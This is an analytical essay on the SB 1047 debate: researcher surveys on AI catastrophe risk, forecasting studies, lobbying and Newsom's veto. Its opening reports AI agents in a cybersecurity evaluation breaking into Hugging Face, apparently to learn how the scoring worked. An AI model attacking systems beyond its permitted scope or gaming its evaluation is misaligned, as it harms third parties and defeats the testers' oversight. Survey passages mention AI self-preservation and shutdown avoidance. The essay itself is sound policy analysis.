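In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the scoring worked.

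Two years earlier, according to Bengio's interim report, AI systems could not carry out cyberattacks that needed long planning. Now a large group of them had attacked a real company that was not supposed to be a target. This is strong evidence for two of the supporters' claims, that such abilities would arrive within years and that a leading developer might fail to contain its own systems. It also illustrates a weakness in Ng's proposal to regulate only applications, since the agents attacked the company during a test, not while serving a customer.

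The break-in fell far short of a critical harm as SB 1047 defined it. A successful attack on a software platform also doesn't show that the same agents could shut down a power grid, much less that they would try to. The break-in might well have counted as a safety incident under the bill, but reporting it to the state would not have stopped it.

An event short of a catastrophe can still reasonably change someone's mind. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a governor gave the worried camp 10% of the weight in 2024, too little to justify signing the bill in the example above. Suppose also that the worried camp would have given a break-in like this a 50% chance of happening by 2026, and the sceptics 5%. After the break-in, the governor should give the worried camp about 53% of the weight, well over the 20% needed to justify signing. But if the sceptics would have given it a 30% chance,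 the worried camp's weight rises only to about 16%, and the veto still looks right. The effect of the incident therefore depends on what chance the sceptics would have given it, and few of them had made forecasts precise enough to tell.

The opponents' forecast is harder to test because Encina and OpenAI predicted how companies would respond to SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. The supporters had predicted what AI would do, which people could observe whether or not the bill passed. SB 53 is a narrower law, so it offers only an indirect test. If investment in California did not fall under SB 53, that would be evidence against the claim that any state law on frontier AI drives companies away, but it would not show that SB 1047 would have been harmless.

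Even that test could mislead, because AI investment has grown so fast that California could attract more money than before while still losing some because of the law. A better measure would be the state's share of national investment before and after SB 53, but the result may depend heavily on how one counts. Encina cited one source in which Bay Area companies had 59% of American job postings related to AI in 2023, and another in which all of California had 15%.

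California's budget analysts were cautious on a similar question. In January 2026, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) assessed a proposed ballot measure to create a state commission to oversee some frontier AI companies. It expected the commission to cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year. It wrote that companies might also change their research or investment plans in response, but that whether they would was "uncertain".

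## How well the famous names represented AI researchers

Journalists covering SB 1047 quoted these six scientists because they were famous. AI researchers as a whole could have leaned heavily one way and still had three famous scientists on each side, though a reader of the coverage could easily have concluded that the field was evenly split. The field is large: when a team at University College London (UCL) searched one online archive for AI papers from 2020 to early 2024, it found more than 165,000 authors.

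Surveys are a better guide to what the other researchers thought, although the largest ones did not ask about the bill.

### The main survey before the veto

In October 2023, four months before Wiener introduced the bill, the research organisation AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. It offered them payment and told them only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress". About 15% took part, 2,778 people in all. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report four questions about disaster. Every participant got the first one and, at random, one of the other three:

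| What respondents estimated | Median answer | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that the long-run effect of AI that outperforms people at every task is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | 38% |
| The chance that AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5% | 47% |
| The chance that people's inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% | 51% |
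| The chance that AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

About 68% of respondents thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one, but nearly half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction.

On these figures, Hinton and Bengio's concern was quite ordinary among AI researchers. LeCun was closer to an outlier, since he had put the chance of an AI catastrophe on this scale below 1%. But many respondents shared some of his impatience, with 55% saying that people's concerns about future AI risks came "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" from misunderstanding AI research.

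Survey respondents also considered Russell's argument that an advanced AI system may give people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want. Fifty-four percent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI.

The percentages are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances might cause extinction, so the outcome in the table's third row cannot be more likely than the one in the second, yet its median is twice as high. The forecasts of timing were also inconsistent. Respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but did not give them an even chance of doing so in every occupation until 2116. The answers are good evidence that many researchers took the possibility of disaster seriously,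 but not of how likely it was.

Critics also suspected bias. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* warned that the survey might lean towards alarm, and other researchers noted that AI Impacts has a particular interest in existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. With a 15% response rate, the result could be much too high if worried people were more likely to reply. In the most extreme case, if nobody who ignored the invitation would have answered 10% or more to the first question, the true share would be about 5%, not 38%.

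Katja Grace, who leads the survey, gave good reasons in her *FAQ* to think the real bias was much smaller. The invitation did not mention risk, and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. The most convincing evidence is that respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. They had no obvious reason to use the survey to raise an alarm.

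The survey also asked how much concern various dangers deserved over the next 30 years, which was more relevant to a governor considering SB 1047 than the extinction questions were. Some 73% of respondents answered "substantial" or "extreme" for AI that lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses. That danger is much closer than extinction to the bill's definition of critical harm. But 86% gave the same answers for AI spreading false information, which the bill did not address, so many respondents would have sympathized with Li's complaint about the bill's priorities.

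### What later surveys added

The UCL team ran its own survey from 20 June to 22 July 2024, while the bill was before the Assembly, but published the results after the veto. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) say they invited 99,516 authors and analysed 4,260 replies, or 4.3% of those invited. Their 7.6% response rate counts everyone who started the questionnaire. Because they analysed replies from such a small share and offered no payment, self-selection is a bigger worry here than in the AI Impacts survey.

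Survey respondents gave 3,718 written answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Malicious use was the most common category, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and lost jobs. Only 3.4% named existential risk, and another 4.0% named the problem of keeping AI aligned with human values and under control.

This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts result, because the two surveys measured different things. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still name misinformation as the biggest worry, perhaps because misinformation is already happening.

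The 3.4% is also a poor measure of concern about the harms in SB 1047. Someone who mainly feared a terrorist making a virus with AI would probably have been counted under "malicious use". But that category was broad, and one of its sample answers is about armies and "profit-hungry corporations". Karanam, the main coder, recalls in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reading thousands of the answers and finding that few described a specific misuse. The survey therefore can't show how many researchers had weapons or power grids in mind.

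In a much smaller study of why researchers disagree, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading AI conference, and received 111 replies. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". These add up to 120%, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. A danger can deserve attention and still be exaggerated, but neither camp in the SB 1047 debate spoke for that view.

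Field found that respondents' beliefs tended to fall into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while others expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation. This resembles the division between LeCun and Hinton.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in those answers. People who are already worried may also be more likely to read about safety. Unfamiliarity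 is also unlikely to explain LeCun's scepticism, since he had been arguing about these ideas in public for years.

Other surveys also suggest that AI researchers don't divide neatly into two opposing camps. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise a study by Bao and co-workers, who surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and classed 41% as ambivalent, meaning they saw both high risks and high benefits. Only 21% were simply positive, and about 10% were sceptical. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists many separate questions on which people who work on AI differ, including whether open models will pose a significant risk and whether AI companies profit from talk of extinction. Someone's answer to one of these questions may be a poor predictor of their answer to another.

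Most of the field shared LeCun's view on one technical point, the limits of current AI methods. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, also summarised by the UCL team, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as a person across all kinds of tasks. This supports his doubts about language models but has little bearing on the bill's concern with weapons and cyberattacks.

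In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, started a panel that questions the same experts repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and about half to each expert's own uncertainty. So even a governor who had picked the best adviser on the panel would have heard a wide range of possibilities. The great majority of the forecasts also fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were predicting, although they date from 2025, before the advances of the following year.

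The results of any such survey depend on whom the organisers count as experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recruited 272 people, nearly all with at least two years of professional work on AI risk. Only nine worked for a company building the most advanced models. Such a group may know the dangers better than the average author of an AI paper, but it probably includes few people who think the dangers are small, since such people seldom make a career of studying them.

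### Would researchers have supported the bill?

Neither of the two large surveys included a question about SB 1047. Researchers' answers about risk don't show whether they supported the bill, because a researcher, like the governor, could believe in the danger without supporting it.

The closest available evidence is mixed. In the AI Impacts survey, 70% of respondents wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research, but funding research, unlike SB 1047, places no duties on companies. Asked what pace of AI progress over five years would make them most optimistic, 35% chose slower than the current speed and 39% chose faster.

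It is even harder to tell from the UCL survey how respondents would have voted on SB 1047. Two-thirds agreed that "the people who create AI systems should be held responsible" for the systems' real-world effects, a view similar to Bengio's, but most also wanted advanced AI models to be open source, which is closer to LeCun's position. These two wishes conflicted under SB 1047, and the survey had no question about which one respondents would give up.

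Karanam notes that researchers' worries about how people use AI match recent calls to regulate uses rather than development, which is Ng's position. But researchers with those worries did not necessarily share his position, because someone who fears that criminals will misuse a model may well want its developer to make misuse harder.

A Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts addressed the subject more directly. According to the UCL team's summary, the experts were more optimistic about AI than the public was, but both groups wanted more regulation. That finding places the experts closer to Li, who asked for a better law, than to people who wanted no law, but it doesn't show whether they would have accepted SB 1047.

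### Why counting signatures doesn't help

Both sides pointed to lists of supporters. The bill's sponsors said more than 70 academic researchers supported it, and Axios reported that about 120 current and former AI company employees had signed the September statement. The *Open Letter* asking for a veto had 228 signatures by mid-September. CalChamber reported the separate statement by academics against the bill but didn't say how many had signed it.

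The veto letter's total, which looks the most impressive, overstates how many AI researchers signed. Anyone could add a name through a form on the website. At least four people appear twice, and the list includes investors, a designer and two people who described themselves as retired. Nine signatories gave their title as professor, associate professor or assistant professor. Seven worked for the start-up Black Forest Labs, six for another start-up, Kindo, and three for Andreessen Horowitz. Colleagues who sign together have probably heard about the letter from each other, so their signatures are not independent opinions.

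Even a list of genuine researchers would not measure opinion, because nobody knows how many people saw it and chose not to sign. In a field where 6,000 researchers favour a bill and 4,000 oppose it, letters signed by 1% of the supporters and 4% of the opponents would have 60 names for the bill and 160 against. Opponents might sign more readily because they expect the bill to harm them, or because their organisers sent more emails. If signature counts measured opinion, supporters of SB 1047 could have claimed an overwhelming win, since more than 7,000 people signed a petition for it.

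A self-selected group can hold very different views from the wider field, as an event on AI risk at Harvard showed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the audience's answers to a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Before the event, the audience's average estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers in the earlier survey. Some of the gap probably comes from changes to the question and from the two years between the surveys, but people who attend an event on AI risk are likely to be worried about it already.

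Surveys also suffer from self-selection, but their organisers know how many people they invited and can check who failed to reply, which the organisers of an open letter can't do. AI Impacts looked up details of non-respondents and found, for example, that women had responded at about two-thirds of the usual rate.

The lists do show that informed people disagreed, sometimes within the same company. People from OpenAI and Meta signed the employees' statement for the bill, while one member of OpenAI's technical staff and three people at Meta signed the veto letter.

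### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether longer discussion would bring camps like these closer together. Its 22 participants disagreed sharply about whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, which the institute defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues (2024) brought together 11 people who were worried about AI risk and 11 sceptics. The worried participants were specialists recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events, and the other two were specialists. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online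 and on video calls, and looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers ought to change somebody's mind. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The sceptics' arguments had little to do with the worried group's small drop. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. These three were partly assuming that governments would act, so their lower estimates are weak support for governments doing nothing.

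Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. Both groups saw about a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. They differed over what would happen next. The worried participants expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by about 2045, while the sceptics' median date was 2450. The sceptics also thought that killing every human would remain difficult even for a very advanced system, and they had more faith in society's ability to respond.

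The disagreement reflected different habits of reasoning. The sceptics observed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the record of more intelligent species, such as humans, wiping out less intelligent ones. Among the questions the participants found most likely to narrow the disagreement was whether independent testers would discover AI systems able to copy themselves and avoid being shut down. But even the answer to that was expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap between the groups.

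The institute chose these 22 people because they disagreed, so the study doesn't measure how common each view is. It was also about the end of civilisation, whereas SB 1047 covered harms as small as a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage, and the groups might have been closer on those. But the study suggests that Newsom could not have settled the scientists' dispute by having them meet, or by waiting a few months for them to agree.

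The governor could not have used past accuracy to decide whom to believe either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists did about equally well on 38 short-term questions from an earlier contest.

Agreement about the probability may matter less for policy than it seems. One sceptic in the 2023 study wrote that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high. The two groups also gave similar odds of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, 40% for the worried participants and 30% for the sceptics.

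### Jobs, investments and a senator's help

Most of the six scientists had ties that might lead people to question their motives.

Li's business ties were the most discussed. TIME described World Labs as a $1 billion start-up with funding from Andreessen Horowitz, which had set up a website urging Californians to write to the legislature against the bill. World Labs had raised $230 million, according to Brice (2024) in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*. The bill would have covered the company only if it spent almost half of that on computing for a single model, so it had little to fear directly. Andreessen Horowitz had more at stake because it backed many AI businesses.

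LeCun worked for Meta, one of the few companies that could expect the bill to cover its future models. He signed the veto letter under his university title, so the letter did not show this. Ng's AI Fund had a stake in start-ups, which benefit from models that bigger companies give away. He had also joined the board of Amazon, which rents out large computing clusters, in April 2024. The bill would have imposed separate duties on the operators of such clusters.

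On the other side, Hinton said he left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. That removed one conflict of interest, though he was 75 and might have retired anyway. Bengio wrote his article with the declared help of Wiener's office. There is no sign that Wiener paid him or wrote his argument, and Bengio had supported the bill since February. But the article was part of the senator's campaign for it as well as a reply to Li. Both men had also staked much of their reputations on the danger being real, which can discourage a change of mind as much as a salary can.

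Interests like these are a reason to check a claim, but they don't show that it is false. Li had the same stake in World Labs when she wrote that the bill ignored deepfakes, which was true, and when she wrote that it would cripple academic research, which was mostly false. Reading the bill was enough to check both claims. It can also be hard to tell whether the interest or the opinion came first, because scientists who are optimistic about AI are more likely to found AI companies, and those who are frightened of it are more likely to leave them.

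A scientist's ties matter most when outsiders cannot check the claim, as with LeCun's judgement that dangerous AI was far away. If he would have said this whether or not it was true, his saying it is not evidence, and listeners have to judge his reasons instead. Hinton's warning that the danger might be near was just as hard to check. Giving up a job to speak freely is good evidence that he believed the warning, but he could still have been wrong.

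## How the scientists' dispute reached the governor

Hinton, Bengio and Russell made their case to Newsom mostly in writing. Li could also make hers in person, because his administration was already working with her institute. Business groups and members of Congress repeated her arguments to him. The public record of these contacts contains letters, speeches and press interviews, but no notes of what anyone told Newsom in private.

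### Li and Newsom before the bill passed

On 29 May 2024, eight days after the Senate passed an early version of SB 1047, Newsom questioned Li on stage in San Francisco at a summit on generative AI that the state ran with Stanford and UC Berkeley. The other guest on stage was Jennifer Chayes, dean of Berkeley's computing college. Newsom had called for the summit in a September 2023 executive order, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom convenes GenAI leaders for landmark summit* (2024), so his ties to the two universities predated the bill.

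Li told Newsom that a crisis on the scale of human extinction was more science fiction than reality, and that disinformation, bias and privacy were "much more real problems", according to Courthouse News' *California governor holds 'fireside chat' about AI*. She also worried that a bill regulating AI models by size, almost certainly SB 1047, might hurt smaller developers while protecting big technology companies. Newsom heard one of her main objections from her nearly ten weeks before she published it.

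Newsom was already wary of new rules, however. *Gavin Newsom warns against perils of over-regulating AI* (White, 2024) reports that he told the same summit, "if we chase the shiny object, we could put ourselves in a perilous position". He avoided taking a position on the bill. But he thought it mattered that the "godmothers and fathers" of the technology were asking for regulation, which he called "a different environment". In May, then, the fame of the worried scientists was a reason for him to consider acting.

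Hinton, Bengio and Russell wrote to the governor in August, but press accounts of his decision mention no meeting between him and any of them. Wiener told KQED, in *California Blinks*, that the governor's office did not engage with his while the bill was going through the legislature, which would have limited his chances to pass on their arguments. Wiener did meet opponents of the bill, including several Stanford professors.

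### From Li's article to Congress and Pelosi

Within a day, the California Chamber of Commerce was promoting Li's article in *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*. On 15 August eight California Democrats in the US House of Representatives, led by Zoe Lofgren, asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. They called it "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks" and complained that it largely ignored "demonstrable AI risks" such as misinformation and deepfakes, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024). Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, joined them and called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", according to Brice's *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI’s potentially catastrophic danger* (2024).

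Both the letter and Pelosi's statement relied on Li. Pelosi wrote that Li was "viewed as California's top AI academic and researcher". According to an account quoted in Astral Codex Ten, a blog that told the story from the supporters' side, both documents cited Li's article prominently, but neither the members nor Pelosi mentioned her ties to Andreessen Horowitz.

This is the best-documented case of one of the six scientists' arguments reaching Newsom through other people. It is less clear that Li's article changed the minds of the members of Congress. Lofgren had written to Wiener opposing the bill by 9 August, three days after the article appeared, so she had probably already been preparing her objections.

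On 19 August Lofgren and her colleague Anna Eshoo wrote to the Speaker of the California Assembly and sent Newsom a copy. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) made much the same case as the earlier letter but did not mention Li. They found a "lack of evidentiary basis" for such a restrictive law and objected that the bill put "speculative misuse" ahead of misuse that was already happening. They cited other researchers' work, including a statistical paper arguing that sudden jumps in language models' abilities may be an illusion. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford computer scientist much less famous than Li, co-wrote that paper.

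Li's article therefore seems to have given the House Democrats a well-known name to quote, but most of their reasons came from elsewhere. Lofgren could also speak to the governor in person. Roll Call published a photograph of the two sitting together at the Democratic National Convention, a few days after she asked him to veto the bill.

### What Newsom said in September

On 17 September Newsom discussed the bill in an on-stage interview with Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, at Dreamforce, the company's conference in San Francisco. Newsom said he was asking himself "what are the demonstrable risks of AI and what are the hypothetical risks?", according to GovTech's *California Governor Signs AI Bill Around Election Misinformation*. The House Democrats had drawn the same distinction a month earlier. Newsom added, "I can't solve for everything," and asked, "What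 can we solve for?", according to TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024).

Newsom also worried about a "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community", a fear Li, Ng and LeCun shared. But TechCrunch understood him to be hinting that people had overstated how much the bill would disrupt the industry overnight. He was more concerned that signing the wrong bills over several years would make California lose its lead. He also said he felt a deep responsibility to address the "more extreme concerns" about AI, which he noted were shared by some of the technology's strongest promoters.

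In an interview for the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*, Newsom recalled watching two leaders in the field argue backstage at the conference about whether he should sign. One told him "absolutely" and the other "absolutely not". The newspaper did not name them, so it isn't known whether either was one of the six scientists. Days before the veto, Newsom called SB 1047 a rare kind of bill where the decision "depends on who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they are.

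If the governor meant literally that the last caller might decide for him, he was undecided until very late and a good argument could have settled the matter. He may have been joking, or trying to keep both sides on good terms while he prepared a veto, since a governor who has made up his mind has little to gain from announcing it early. But the remark is unflattering to him, which makes it a little more believable. Nobody has publicly identified the last caller.

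In those final days, on 24 September, Li and her co-authors published their essay calling for a high standard of evidence, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). It pointed to the debate over SB 1047 as a sign that researchers lacked consensus, and said there was "no solid evidence" behind the computing thresholds in the European Union's AI Act and President Biden's executive order, from which SB 1047 had taken its main figure.

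### The veto message, line by line

Five days later Newsom (2024) sent his veto message to the state Senate. It is a little over two pages long, and most of its arguments resemble positions the scientists had taken:

| Newsom's point | Closest position among the six | Others who took a similar position |
|---|---|---|
| The bill ignored whether a system was in a high-risk setting | Ng | Google, Meta, OpenAI, NetChoice |
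| It covered only the largest and most expensive models | Li, who called the threshold arbitrary | The Assembly privacy committee, in part |
| Smaller, specialised models may be just as dangerous | No close match | The Assembly privacy committee, more cautiously |
| Rules must rest on evidence and an "empirical trajectory analysis" | Li | Lofgren and Eshoo |
| California cannot wait for a major catastrophe | Hinton, Bengio and Russell | Wiener |
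| People who see "no problem here to solve" are wrong | Hinton, Bengio and Russell, against LeCun | Wiener |
| California may have to act without Congress | Hinton, Bengio and Russell | Wiener, against Lofgren |
| Nothing on open source, liability or shutdown | Li's main objections, left out | Meta, the Chamber of Commerce |

Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, concluded that supporters and opponents generally wanted both safety and innovation, but differed over the "likelihood and imminence" of harm. On that question Newsom was closer to Hinton and Bengio than to LeCun. The day he vetoed the bill, he signed a law requiring the state's emergency services office to assess AI threats to critical infrastructure, including those that could cause mass casualties. He disagreed with the bill's supporters about the remedy, and on that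 he was closer to Ng and Li.

Newsom's complaint about high-risk settings is where he comes closest to Ng's argument. He objected that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" as long as a large system performed them, which is much like Ng's point about motors and blenders. But many other opponents of the bill shared this objection, and a coalition that included NetChoice had raised it with Newsom in August, so he could have taken the idea from any of them.

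Newsom also did not consistently adopt Ng's principle that safety is a property only of applications. In the announcement that accompanied the veto, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (California Governor's Office, 2024), he asked experts to study "frontier models and their capabilities". If Ng were right, there would be much less reason to study the models.

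Newsom's veto message leaves out Li's main objections, but that does not show she had little influence. He had raised the danger to open source himself only 12 days earlier, so the message is not a complete list of his reasons. He may have dropped the point because it sounded like the industry's case, or because the August amendments had already weakened it. The message instead gives only a general warning about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement".

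Senator Scott Wiener thought the governor's veto message contradicted itself. In a statement from his office, he summarised its criticisms as "that the bill doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". He also called it "patently absurd" to imply that a bill shaped by leading AI researchers had no basis in evidence. But leading researchers were also among those who said the evidence was missing, which weakens his reply.

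### Where did the point about small models come from?

Newsom gave no source for his claim that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". Astral Codex Ten doubted that "a single person in the world" really held this opinion. Opponents had spent months demanding that the bill exempt small developers, and supporters had gladly agreed, so hardly anyone wanted a veto on the grounds that the bill regulated too few models.

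The claim that smaller models could be dangerous was an unusual reason for a veto, but it was not new. Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, because a fairly small model that specialises in biology might help someone design a pathogen. That threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general one. In its June analysis, the Assembly committee had also acknowledged that models below the bill's threshold might become dangerous.

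Newsom's staff could have found the idea in either document, or an adviser could have suggested it. No published evidence shows which. One of the anonymous supporters quoted by Astral Codex Ten suggested instead that Newsom was clumsily expressing Ng's position and wanted to regulate the uses of AI rather than the models.

The claim is also a better argument for amending the bill than for rejecting it. If small biology models are dangerous, the legislature could have added a lower threshold for them, as Biden had done. The veto left both small and large models without these rules.

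### Ng's thanks and Li's appointment

Ng celebrated the veto in a letter to readers, *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, and thanked by name eight people he considered instrumental in defeating the bill. Two of them, Li and LeCun, were among the six famous scientists, and four were investors, including Marc Andreessen and his partner Martin Casado. Ng called LeCun "a powerful advocate for open research and open source". He credited Li and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, "who connected with politicians".

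Ng had campaigned against the bill and probably knew a good deal about who had done what. His remark also fits Wiener's account of meeting Stanford professors. But he didn't identify the politicians or describe the conversations, and people tend to give credit generously in letters of thanks. His remark is good evidence that Li's institute lobbied, but not that the lobbying worked. Ng also quoted Newsom's lines about trajectory analysis and demonstrable risks with approval, but left out Newsom's disagreement with those who saw no problem to solve.

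Newsom's choice of advisers is stronger evidence of whom he trusted. On the day of the veto, he announced that Li, Chayes and Tino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, would help lead the state's work on new guardrails. He had shared a stage with Li and Chayes in May. He did not name Hinton, Bengio or Russell, although Russell, like Chayes, worked at Berkeley.

The California Governor's Office published statements from all three advisers in the same announcement, so its staff must have been in touch with them before the veto became public. The office also assigned them to produce a "trajectory analysis", which Newsom said the bill lacked. His office evidently planned the veto and the follow-up work together. It isn't clear when that planning started, or whether anyone asked Li for her opinion of the bill during it.

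Supporters of the bill were annoyed. Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) reports that Teri Olle of Economic Security California, which co-sponsored the bill, called it "ironic" to put outspoken opponents in charge of safety guardrails. Li replied that if leaders of start-ups and universities had a conflict of interest, so did the leaders of Big Tech, who still had "the biggest seat at the table".

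### Companies, donors and Democrats

Many people who had never trained a neural network also wanted a veto, and each group's influence should have left different traces.

If lobbying by companies influenced the veto, there should be evidence of spending, company arguments in the veto message, and a pattern of Newsom rejecting other bills that the industry disliked. The Los Angeles Times reported that Google and Facebook together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying the state in the first half of 2024, though on dozens of other policies as well as SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist close to Newsom, according to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion article in favour of the bill.

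Newsom's veto message is a poor match for the companies' case. In a veto request of 6 September, CalChamber (2024) complained of "untenable liability risks", "kill switches" and duties to identify customers, and Newsom mentioned none of them. His record on other bills is mixed. He twice vetoed bills backed by the Teamsters union that would have required human operators in self-driving trucks, but in 2024 he signed a law limiting "addictive feeds" for children, which two technology trade groups opposed. The industry was divided over SB 1047 too. Elon Musk supported it, and Anthropic gave it qualified support.

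Friends and donors may leave fewer traces because they can telephone. Benioff is godfather to Newsom's oldest child, and the investor Ron Conway gave more than $100,000 to help Newsom defeat a recall attempt. Transformer reported that Conway had lobbied hard against SB 1047, and Astral Codex Ten gave a similar account, but neither gave details of any conversation between Conway and Newsom. Conway welcomed the veto, but he would have done so whether or not he had caused it. He had also supported Wiener in the past, so he was not simply a member of an opposing faction.

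The case that senior Democrats influenced Newsom is stronger. They wrote to him before he decided, Lofgren met him in person that same month, and he later used their distinction between demonstrable and hypothetical risks. Pelosi, who was close to him, praised the veto less than an hour after it came out, according to Politico. But Newsom rejected one of Lofgren's central arguments, that the subject should be left to the federal government. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted".

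Some people suspected that Pelosi opposed the bill to hurt Wiener, who might run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. She told KQED that her position had "nothing to do with elections". Her opposition could have influenced Newsom whatever her motive.

### California's lead and national ambition

Newsom was worried about over-regulation before the campaign against SB 1047 gathered strength, and he behaved similarly on other technologies. This is what we would expect if he mainly wanted to protect California's lead in AI. In May he said he did not want to "cede this space to other states or other countries", and he made the same argument against the bills on driverless trucks. He has long disliked fussy rules. The Los Angeles Times reported that he went into politics partly because a city regulation made him install a mop sink in his carpeted wine shop.

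The state budget gave him another reason, because California depends heavily on income tax from wealthy technology workers and investors. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, told Politico that Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill that faced so much organised opposition from the industry that causes the largest swings in that revenue.

This explanation has the best evidence, but it is incomplete. Newsom signed 17 other AI bills that month, so he cannot have thought that every rule endangered California's lead. He described some of them as "more surgical" than SB 1047, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024). He seems to have objected to broad rules for the companies that build the largest models, but he still had to decide that SB 1047 was too broad, and Li or Ng could have helped him reach that view.

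National ambition is the hardest of these explanations to test, because the evidence for it consists almost entirely of other people's guesses about Newsom's motives. Catie Stewart, a consultant who had worked for Wiener, told Politico that a governor who hoped to run for president would not want to anger rich donors. But he would also want votes, and Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording both sides had agreed on, according to Astral Codex Ten. KQED also pointed out that Kamala Harris was the Democratic presidential candidate that autumn, so Newsom's own ambitions were presumably on hold.

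Under some of these explanations, the scientists could also have influenced the decision. If Pelosi helped to persuade Newsom, Li may have had some influence through her, because Pelosi used Li's standing to support her position. If he mainly wanted to protect California's lead, Li, Ng and LeCun helped by telling him that the bill threatened it.

### Did the dispute change the decision?

The scientists' dispute could have changed Newsom's mind, tipped a close decision, or helped him justify a veto he had chosen on other grounds.

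There is little sign that the scientists' dispute changed Newsom's mind. None of his public remarks suggests that he ever leaned towards signing the bill. He was already warning against over-regulation in May, on the same day that Li criticised the bill in front of him. Politico called the veto "one of Newsom's least surprising moves of the year".

More plausibly, the dispute tipped a close decision, as Newsom's comments about the last caller and the backstage debate suggest. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, gave KQED a plausible explanation: many people in Sacramento lack the technical knowledge to predict what such a bill would do, so a veto may have seemed the safer step. If he is right, it hardly mattered which scientists had the better arguments, because their disagreement was enough to leave Newsom unsure. But uncertainty favours a veto only for someone who fears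 damaging an industry more than leaving a danger unregulated, as Newsom's remarks about California's dominance suggest he did.

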